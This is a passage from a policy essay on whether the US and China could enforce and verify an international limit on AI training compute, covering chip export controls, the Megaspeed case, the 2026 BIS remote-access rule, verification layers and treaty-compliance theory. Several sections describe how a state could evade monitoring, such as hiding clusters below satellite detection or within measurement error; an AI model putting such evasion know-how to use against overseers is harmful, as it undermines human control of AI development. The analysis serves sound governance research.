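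American policy has also kept changing. In December 2025, prosecutors announced charges against two Chinese men over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of chips, including H200s. Trump had just decided to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, according to Gamereactor's *US accuses two Chinese men of smuggling Nvidia chips*. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse licences for such exports with case-by-case review. One condition is that shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive. Officials can still enforce rules that change, but companies have less reason to invest in complying with rules that may be gone in a year.

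### The Megaspeed case

American enforcement can also be slow even when officials already know whom they suspect. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials in June. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, and the Justice Department took over a criminal investigation.

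The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign buyers, until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the visit. It acted about two weeks after news broke of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive. Some American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls the suspicion groundless, and the attorney general has said that investigators have reached no conclusion. Huang resigned and then returned to his post on the day of the listing. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the department cited a risk of diversion but made no finding that any took place.

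According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), the Commerce Department had added nobody to its blacklist since October 2025. Scott Bessent publicly blamed the department for the delay, and Democrats in Congress are investigating whether Nvidia influenced it. A year without new listings, followed by seven in one day during a scandal, looks like campaign-style enforcement. American officials had legal authority and a suspect, but they seem to have had no reason to hurry until newspapers covered the scandal.

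Experts also disagree about what the listing does. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, argues that it will hardly affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's chips, because the department left out a designation that extends such listings to many foreign-made goods, and Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and that the listing makes the department likely to refuse licences it might otherwise have granted. The Tom's Hardware reading seems stronger for advanced chips.

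In June 2025, after one request for records and one inspection, Nvidia, the dominant supplier, stopped selling to a customer worth billions of dollars. That decision came well before the government blacklisted the customer, and it may have mattered more than the blacklisting. When there are few suppliers, a government can achieve a lot by putting pressure on one of them.

### The chip rule of November 2026

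Until November 2026, Chinese companies could lawfully rent many of the chips they were not allowed to buy. On 16 November, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule to close this gap, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although it carries the bureau's name.

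Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company with its headquarters in China more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, an American measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a calculation that this equals about 750 H100s. At 40 per cent of full speed, 750 H100s would carry out:

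750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

They would reach the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft after about 39 days. So a rule that makes it harder to train a frontier model would still allow runs that a strict treaty would ban. Data centres that share work count together, but a company could rent just under the limit from each of several that don't.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the parties file monthly reports. These reports must include the buyer, its ultimate owner, the product, the quantity and the destination, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). MIRI's Article VI would require a similar record for new AI chips, but the US reports cover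 only five countries and only some buyers.

Sellers have to do much of the checking. An exporter must keep records of how a data centre screens its customers, and must treat it as a warning sign if the centre cannot answer its questions. Washington has a principal-agent problem too, because it relies on companies that earn money from the sales they are supposed to question. CNAS had recommended software that lets owners prove that a chip is not in China. Like the automatic smog monitors, this software would reduce reliance on the word of people with an interest in the answer.

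Data centres that already provide this access have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, so the first test of the rule comes in mid-February 2027. If few apply and Chinese companies keep training models abroad, the rule will have failed like the one it replaced, the Biden administration's worldwide framework for AI chips. That framework remained in the regulations for almost two years but was never enforced. Washington will also depend on its partners. NextShark reports that Malaysia plans to tell its data centres not to host or serve Megaspeed and the other six companies on the list.

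### Rules for American laboratories

A treaty would require Washington to restrict what American companies build at home, and it has much less experience with that than with export controls, which restrict what they sell to China. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and neither president tried to stop a run.

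The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026, goes beyond reporting but has less legal force. Each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company could therefore keep training even if its auditor found a serious problem. The accord might still help the government, since auditors who learn how these companies work would be valuable if Congress later passed a law.

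States have gone further. California's SB 53 (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers of these models must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. It does not require companies to hire outside auditors. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of training such a model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither law caps training, and the single federal standard that Trump wants could replace both.

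The United States has tools that China lacks. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays people who report fraud a share of the penalty. CNAS estimates that the scheme has helped collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011, based on the rewards paid, and proposes a similar one for chip smuggling. An engineer at an American laboratory who saw an illegal training run could report it, hire a lawyer and talk to a journalist. But companies could also challenge a limit in court and keep training if a judge suspended it. Washington could probably enforce a clear statute against a handful of laboratories whose data centres are visible from the road, but Congress has not written one.

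### Which side a compute limit falls on

In both the Chinese and American cases, the government can act quickly against a few large targets once its leaders care, but has trouble with small ones that somebody has a reason to protect.

| Task | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a few large, visible operations | Strong when it is a top priority, as in the first weeks of the mining ban | Probably strong with a clear law, but untested on AI training |
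| Finding many small operations | Weak, as with bitcoin miners and CFC-11 factories | Weak, as with chip smugglers and their shell companies |
| Keeping a rule in force for years | Uneven, though the filing of AI models has been steady | Uneven, because chip rules change with each president and sometimes within a term |
| Getting honest reports | Weak where local officials have a stake, better with automatic monitors | Better at home, with whistleblowers and courts, than abroad |

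A compute limit can fall on either side of this divide, depending on where the parties set it. One H100 running for a year at 40 per cent of full speed carries out about 1.26 × 10²² operations. The number of chips that could reach a limit within a year is therefore:

10²⁶ ÷ (1.26 × 10²²) ≈ 8,000 chips

10²⁴ ÷ (1.26 × 10²²) ≈ 80 chips

Both governments could probably police a training limit of 10²⁶ FLOP at home if their leaders wanted to, using inspectors, power meters and the companies' own records. The 8,000 H100s involved need a large building and a large power supply, and not many companies own that many. The limit in MIRI's draft, 10²⁴ FLOP, would require a kind of enforcement that both governments do badly, because the 80 H100s involved cost about $2.5 million at 2025 prices and would fit in an ordinary office building. MIRI proposes registering every group of more than 16 H100s, but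 the governments would then have to get thousands of small owners onto the register.

Conflicting interests would make even the higher limit harder to keep than one would expect from these numbers. China's leaders could make the limit a priority for a year, as they did with mining, and then find provinces with expensive new data centres interpreting the rules loosely. In Washington, the pressure would come from the companies and their investors, who could lobby Congress and the president directly. Automatic reporting and foreign inspectors would help in both countries, because neither depends on the goodwill of local officials or sales departments.

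A limit that is easy to enforce at first may become harder to enforce. A model that takes 8,000 chips to train today would take about 80 in a little over four years, even on the lowest of Barnett's estimates of how fast training methods improve. The two governments would have to lower the limit to keep up, and inspectors who started with a few huge data centres would have to search for small, scattered sites, as Chinese officials still do with bitcoin miners.

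## Could a capable state hide a forbidden AI project?

If a government ordered one of its companies to break a limit in secret, the other side would have to find out soon enough to respond, without relying on that government's word. The other side's chances of doing this depend on how many chips the project needs and how much access the suspected country allows.

In their working paper for the research organisation RAND, Baker and colleagues list four things that inspectors would have to establish:

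- Declared chips did the work that their owners reported.
- That work followed the rules.
- Declared chips did no other large job in secret.
- Nobody has a large group of undeclared chips.

A government that wants to cheat needs only one weak point in the inspections. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching a false report but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden site, the government would use a hidden site, and the chance of catching it would be 20 per cent. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. The methods they describe rely on samples and estimates, so a much smaller project could go undetected because it falls within the measurement error.

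### Finding and counting the chips

Verification starts with owners declaring how many AI chips they have and where. Inspectors then visit the data centres to count the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that governments could start doing this immediately with existing technology, provided the inspected country let inspectors in and allowed them to leave cameras behind.

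Inspectors do not have to check every chip. Suppose that a site declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are somewhere else. If inspectors look for n chips chosen at random from the owner's list, the chance that at least one is missing is about:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1,000 of a state's 100,000 chips were missing, inspectors who tried to locate a random 300 of the 100,000 would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one was gone. If only 100 were missing, that chance would fall to about 26 per cent, and inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips to raise it to 95 per cent again.

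Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of four milliseconds means the chip is within 600 kilometres. Several servers can narrow this to a region without revealing the building. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought a secure version was at least two years away, because a well-resourced government could probably defeat the security of existing chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their paper still lists better protection against tampering as unfinished work.

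Both methods track the chips instead of searching for buildings. Scher and Thiergart prefer this because few of the world's tens of thousands of data centres contain AI chips, and because developers may increasingly be able to train one model across several sites.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Counting chips does not reveal what their owners do with them, since most chips that can run a finished model can also train a new one. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish all four points on its own. Using several would protect against any one of them failing. If three independent layers each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it is 87.5 per cent.

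One layer is inside the AI chips, where built-in security features would keep a signed record of what each chip computed. Inspectors could test those records without seeing the model itself. No other layer gives such a detailed view. But the evidence would come from the same chips that were under suspicion, so Chinese inspectors would have to trust chips designed by Nvidia, and American inspectors those designed by Huawei. Such features have often failed. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security device that had a high security certification. If the chips turned out to be insecure, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

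Two more layers use separate devices, which both countries can examine before anyone installs them. Network taps would record a random sample of the data that chips exchange, so inspectors could look for traffic that did not fit the declared job. To capture all the traffic, manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware around the chips. Sensors would measure power use and other physical signs of how hard the chips were working. Inspectors would rerun random parts of the declared jobs on a computer that both sides had secured, then check whether those jobs accounted for all the work. This check would give only an estimate, and at a site with 100,000 chips, an error of 1 per cent equals the work of 1,000 chips.

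The remaining layers depend largely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and each country's own intelligence services. They need no new technology, and they can also expose attempts to tamper with the devices. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 named 529 and Google's on Gemini named 1,254, probably without counting many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. If each of n people independently has a probability p of revealing a secret project in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is:

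1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 287 people independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the project, the chance that at least one does is about 94 per cent. A government with strong control over its citizens could lower both the number of people and each person's chance of exposing the project. At 0.1 per cent each, the overall chance would fall to about 25 per cent. With 20 carefully chosen people at 1 per cent each, it would be about 18 per cent. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people an AI project needs. They suggest that countries could require AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them, but the people running a secret project could try to remove that behaviour.

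The layers differ greatly in how much they require from the inspected country:

| Layer | What the inspected country has to allow | What a rival can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Approved chips and software, and inspections for tampering | Build the features into chips it sells abroad |
| Network taps | Installation of the taps, and access to readable traffic | Nothing |
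| Sensors | Meters in data centres, records of jobs, and a jointly secured computer | Nothing |
| Whistleblower programmes | Regular private contact with staff, and protection for those who report | Offer rewards and asylum |
| Staff interviews | Access to employees who can answer freely | Question people who have left the country |
| National intelligence | Nothing | Use satellites, informants, intercepted communications and hacking |

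*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also treats whistleblowing as something one country can encourage in another without that government's cooperation. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowing would work much less well that way, because inspectors could not meet staff regularly. If a rival refused all access, Washington or Beijing would therefore rely mainly on its intelligence services.

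Even with full access, the technical layers are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade them until researchers solve a long list of problems. The grants they mention for this type of hardware were $4.1 million in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025, while the AI industry invests hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

### Tracing the world's chips

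None of this monitoring works at a site that inspectors do not know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, argue that finding undeclared chips will become impossible first as dangerous models need less compute. Inspectors can cut the power to a known site if monitoring fails there, and governments can stop the few factories that make chips if tracking new ones fails, but neither remedy works on a site that nobody has found.

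Koopmanschap and Barten estimate a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, on the order of a million chips. They start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them (78 per cent) to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without identifying the companies, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

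A million missing chips would have about 12 times the computing power of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, if each chip equals one H100. They would probably be spread over many owners and countries, but a government would need only a tenth of them for a very large project. The number of chips smuggled into China in 2024, by CNAS's median estimate, would also be enough.

The upper limit also assumes that the traced chips, whose owners are known, are where those owners say they are. Epoch had matched only 15 per cent of the chips, about three million, to particular sites, though it looked only for large sites. If a government ordered a well-known company to take part in a secret project, the company's chips would still count as traced. The figure of a million is therefore a real limit only once inspectors have visited the known owners and counted their chips.

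Beijing would probably know more about American AI at first than Washington would about Chinese AI. Epoch confirms its findings with building permits, company documents and satellite images, and American companies publish more of those documents than Chinese companies do. A global estimate of data centres cited by Koopmanschap and Barten probably left out some Chinese ones. But public records would help Beijing less if Washington ran its own project in secret.

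### How large a hidden site could be

A large site is conspicuous because of the power it uses. Assume that an H100 draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, the network and the cooling:

100,000 chips × 1.3 kW = 130 MW

A data centre with the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips would continuously draw about 130 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 100,000 American homes. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which takes a lot of machinery to remove. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about one kilowatt per chip, which gives 100 megawatts. The chips at Horinger use 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so the same computing power would take 210 megawatts. China's less efficient chips therefore make its large sites easier to notice. But such sites would not stand out in national electricity figures, because 130 megawatts is only about 0.01 per cent of China's average generation.

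Koopmanschap and Barten rated three ways of finding a site from outside, according to its size in H100-equivalents:

| Method | Cooperation needed | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | None | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Access to airspace | Works | Works | Works partly | Fails |
| Electricity records | Help from power companies | Works | Works partly | Works partly | Fails |

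Cooling is the main difference between hiding 10,000 chips and hiding 1,000. A site with 10,000 H100s could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it would need cooling equipment usually found on much larger buildings. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. The equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites, because more places use similar amounts of power. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 H100s. Between 10,000 and 30,000 have a capacity above 0.1 megawatts, roughly the demand of 100 H100s, and millions of ordinary businesses use that much power too.

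These ratings apply only when nobody is trying to hide the site. When somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten rate all three methods as only partly effective at 100,000 chips and ineffective at the smaller sizes. They conclude that outsiders could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

Their forum post *Is a pause enforceable?* is more optimistic, concluding that a pause seems enforceable as long as training a dangerous model takes more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The post adds that concealment may raise this number. For a treaty between rivals, that caveat matters more than the main conclusion, because a government breaking its promise will try to hide it. Scher and Thiergart more cautiously suggested in 2024 that searching for secret data centres might work above 50,000 chips. Because a determined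 state could evade satellite imaging, Baker and colleagues count it only as a supplement to their six layers.

The evidence for the figure of 10,000 is also weak. It comes from one computer program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies have better images than the public and can combine them with informants and intercepted messages, so they may find smaller sites, but nobody outside the agencies knows how much smaller.

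### Why a low limit depends on counting chips

Whether these site sizes are small enough depends on where a treaty sets its limit. Proposals range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP for a training run. Assume that an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is 40 per cent of its full speed. A run at the strict end, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, takes:

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds ≈ 29,000 chip-days

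That is 1,000 chips for about a month. Higher limits take proportionally more:

| Size of training run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |

A government that wanted to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a month would need a site that satellites have a fair chance of finding. A site that could do 10²⁴ FLOP in a month would be hard to see from outside even if nobody tried to hide it. A treaty that sets its limit at 10²⁴ FLOP therefore has to rely on knowing where the chips are.

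That requires very accurate records. A thousand chips are about 0.005 per cent of the 20.2 million that Epoch counted, while Koopmanschap and Barten expect about 5 per cent to remain untraced even after further work. To exclude a hidden group of 100,000, the records could be off by no more than 0.5 per cent. Low limits also make measurement errors at declared sites more serious. The 1 per cent error at a site with 100,000 chips would be enough to hide a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP every month.

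Verification may not need to provide absolute certainty that no state is cheating. Scher and Thiergart suggest that it should aim to make violations many times more expensive, for example by making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. A government might then decide that a slow project with a few hundred chips was not worth the risk of exposure. That decision would depend on what the project could achieve, which would increase every year as training methods improved.

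### Factories as the place to count

Foreign sales records do not show the chips a country makes for itself. American officials investigating Megaspeed could ask Nvidia what it had sold, but outsiders have to estimate how many chips Huawei makes and can rarely see who receives them. If Epoch's estimate of 880,000 H100-equivalents for 2026 were 10 per cent too low, the difference would be about 88,000, slightly more than the total at the Horinger site. A 10 per cent error will amount to more chips as Huawei's production grows.

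Chip factories are much harder to hide than data centres. Scher and Thiergart counted fewer than 20 plants worldwide that make cutting-edge AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a plant is too large and complex for anyone to build secretly today, and they expect this to remain true for some years. Even if simpler chips became good enough for dangerous models, the factories making them would still be easier to find than the data centres using them. Inspectors could also count high-bandwidth memory, since three companies outside China make almost all of it and few Chinese factories can produce it. With access to SMIC, CXMT and the plants that assemble finished chips, inspectors could track most of what China adds to its chip supply.

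Inspectors would need to count finished chips as well as silicon wafers, because manufacturers keep secret what share of the chips on each wafer work. If inspectors assumed 30 per cent when the true share was 40, they would miss a quarter of the working chips. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore propose following each chip through testing, packaging and installation.

If every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. That search would still be harder the longer governments waited, because factories add millions of chips a year and, as Epoch's count shows, many can go missing when nobody tracks them from the start. A Chinese chip industry would make it harder to count the chips China already has, but if Beijing admitted inspectors, they could control new supply largely by monitoring a few factories.

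### When better monitoring makes an agreement harder

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can check each other's compliance. Better monitoring should make governments more willing to sign, but Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that improving one part of verification can make another part worse. He imagines a modest agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but do not cap them.

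Arms control usually involves a trade-off between openness and security, since inspectors who check for cheating may also discover military weaknesses. Daley thinks that in AI this trade-off can feed on itself:

1. Inspectors collect data about how a country uses its chips.
2. Better analysis, often by AI, finds more violations in the data but also more secrets, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power.
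3. The inspected country provides less data, partly because it fears what future tools could extract from stored records.
4. The other country becomes less sure that nobody is cheating.
5. Opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which makes the fear of spying worse.

Daley's account of the role of domestic opponents draws on Nancy Gallagher's work on the politics of nuclear verification. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but no measurement could prove that seven inspections were enough and three were too few. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language,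 and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

Daley's argument is plausible, but his main historical example only partly supports it. The number of inspections mattered in 1963 because seismic instruments were too weak, and better ones would have reduced the need for foreign inspectors. He does not describe a case in which better monitoring made governments less willing to agree, and he says that some of what he asks of AI verification is still conjecture.

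Privacy-preserving checks could weaken the cycle at the second step. Both countries would examine a test program in advance, then run it on secure hardware, where it could inspect a secret model and report only "pass" or "fail". According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has already tried confidential safety tests like this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Daley accepts that such methods can limit what a single check reveals. But the research he cites reduced leaks in only six narrow tasks, and a foreign intelligence service could combine many harmless answers with satellite images and hiring records. Even with a mathematical guarantee, Washington and Beijing would still have to decide how much remaining risk to accept.

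Whistleblowers could reduce doubt without giving inspectors more technical data, since an engineer can say whether a laboratory broke a particular rule without handing over its model. Baker and colleagues propose limiting reports and interviews to narrow questions agreed beforehand. The host government may still suspect that private meetings with foreigners are a way to recruit spies. Interviews would also provide little reassurance if people were afraid to talk, however many inspectors held.

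The choice of rule also affects how much inspectors need to know. Baker and colleagues consider reports about who owns chips much less sensitive than reports about what the chips are doing, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Scher and Thiergart favour slow connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, a measure that MIRI's draft treaty also includes. Inspectors could check this without reading any code, and they would learn even less from chips that were switched off. But rules like these would also prevent some harmless work, so a government worried about spying would have to accept a cruder limit than it might otherwise want.

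Daley wants both countries to test methods together before they take fixed positions on a treaty. An international Group of Scientific Experts did this for nuclear tests over two decades, and negotiators later used its work in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Negotiators on AI would not have that much time, because better training methods could within a few years let a dangerous project fit into a site too small to find from outside.

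## Would a capable state keep an agreement it could break?

Inspectors can report that a country has broken an AI agreement, but they cannot make it comply. The United States and China could both break any limit they signed. Whether they would depends on what they could gain by cheating or leaving, and on how the other side could respond. Scholars have argued since the 1990s about why states break treaties, and their explanations lead to different expectations about whether states would keep an AI agreement.

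### Why states break treaties

In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. A government helps to write the terms and does not have to sign a treaty that harms it. Once it has signed, its officials follow the rules largely out of routine, because weighing the costs and benefits every time would take too much work. Chayes and Chayes attribute most failures to comply to unclear wording, a lack of capacity, or the time that social and economic changes take.

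Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because only states carry out such tests. But a state has to control factories and drivers to reduce pollution, which takes laws, inspectors and money. Four years after the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members were fully reporting their CFC use, and most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help. Chayes and Chayes therefore prefer assistance and clearer rules to sanctions. They also think a treaty can survive some rule-breaking, much as motorways still work when most drivers go slightly over the speed limit.

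Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that states comply because most treaties require so little of them. Similarly, a school orchestra that gives up most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes if it also switches to easier pieces. The paper defines a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The 1972 SALT agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States was not building any. SALT II then allowed each side 40 per cent more intercontinental missiles with multiple warheads.

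Downs and colleagues model the problem with two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent. If a treaty cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even a threat to end cooperation for ever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The numbers depend on the assumptions, but in general a demanding treaty needs a heavy penalty.

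From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but they discharged between 3 and 30 times the limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and detention cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Almost all tankers complied, although the separate tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo. The new rule was easier to check, and breaking it cost more.

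### What the two theories predict for AI

Both governments could probably enforce a training limit of 10²⁶ FLOP at home, so neither could credibly blame a violation on a lack of capacity. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, that excuse would be credible again. At the higher limit, Chayes and Chayes would expect few deliberate violations but many arguments about wording. For example, developers now train models partly on text that other models produce, and a treaty would have to specify whether producing that text counts towards the limit. Clear definitions would prevent many of these arguments, and a dispute body could settle others.

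Their tolerance of small violations suits AI less well. One speeding driver does little harm to the road system, but a single forbidden training run could produce a dangerous model. They accept that security treaties need stricter compliance than most because the stakes are higher.

Downs and colleagues would look at how much the limit demanded. A rule that companies must report large training runs is shallow, because the companies could continue the runs. The two governments would probably obey it, but we could infer little from that about whether they would obey a cap. The 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft treaty is extremely deep, because it would stop companies from doing what their investors pay for, so it would need punishments that neither country has ever accepted from the other.

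This seems the better guide to a demanding limit, but it leaves room for an agreement in two ways. First, governments could regulate equipment, as they did with tankers. Slow connections between groups of chips, which MIRI's draft also proposes, are the nearest equivalent to the ballast tanks. Second, what governments want could change. Downs and colleagues admit that new ideas, technology and prices have done more for cooperation than all efforts at enforcement. If both governments came to believe that training beyond some level would probably cause a catastrophe, they would want to stop there anyway. The limit would then be shallow by Downs and colleagues' definition and much easier to keep.

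### Why a lasting agreement is harder to negotiate

Governments are more likely to keep an agreement if they expect to need each other's cooperation for a long time. Suppose that a state gains G once by cheating, after which the agreement collapses and the state loses L every year that the agreement would otherwise have lasted. If the agreement has a probability q of surviving from one year to the next, the state does better to comply as long as:

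G < L × q ÷ (1 − q)

If q is 0.95, a state gains from cheating only if cheating is worth more than 19 years of cooperation. If q is 0.75, the threshold is only three years. Barnett estimates that a fixed compute limit might stop working within one to four years. That would weaken compliance as well as enforcement, because states have little reason to keep an agreement that will soon be useless. The formula also assumes that cheating does not remove the other side's ability to respond. A state that expected one secret project to give it decisive power would not worry about losing future cooperation.

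Expecting an agreement to last can also make it harder to reach. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that states have to agree on terms before they can enforce them. The longer they expect a deal to last, the more its exact terms matter, and the more reason each side has to hold out for better ones. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely, and concluded that this gave the United States bargaining power it should not give up for little in return. He thought the arms race was costly but expected the Soviet Union to tire of it first.

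By the time the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated SALT, they could check each other's missiles by satellite. Fearon found that the main difficulty was deciding which missiles to count and how many each side could have. He is cautious about generalizing from such cases because the record omits negotiations that governments never seriously attempted, believing any deal would be unenforceable. Monitoring problems were one reason the talks in the 1950s were not serious.

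Scott Bessent's argument that the American lead makes China willing to negotiate resembles Dulles's. Beijing, however, could hold out because it expects its chip industry to catch up. Both governments could believe that waiting would strengthen their position. A permanent freeze would be especially hard to negotiate because it might preserve the American lead for decades. A limit lasting two or three years, with a right to renegotiate, would be easier to accept, but each side would lose less by breaking it.

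### When inspections reveal too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman blame the scarcity of agreements on the trade-off between openness and security that Daley also discusses. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, no agreement is possible, even if both would be better off with one. They argue that this trade-off undermined arms control in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War.

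Soviet leaders made the same complaint at the time. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied that inspectors would spy, Nikita Khrushchev answered that nobody can stop a mouse from going for cheese, according to Fearon. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere avoided the problem, because each country could detect the other's tests from outside and resume its own if necessary.

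An AI agreement would have two versions of this trade-off. The first involves theft, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, whereas counting missiles does not reveal how to build one. The second involves attack, because a complete register of AI data centres is also a list of targets, and data centres are far easier to destroy than missiles in hardened silos or submarines. The danger of attack is smaller for large commercial sites, which satellites can already find, than for military ones.

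Governments could plausibly accept this. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, which are also vulnerable. He argues that AI verification could become about as acceptable as nuclear verification if engineers first developed secure ways to check chips without exposing what ran on them, and if governments started with a limited system. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors, for example, began with research reactors and only later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. But a government might guard its best AI laboratory much more closely than a nuclear power station, because power stations do not determine which country leads in a military technology.

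### Soviet germ weapons

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned germ weapons but provided no inspections. Soviet leaders then expanded their programme. Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian and employed perhaps 30,000 people, ran much of it. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

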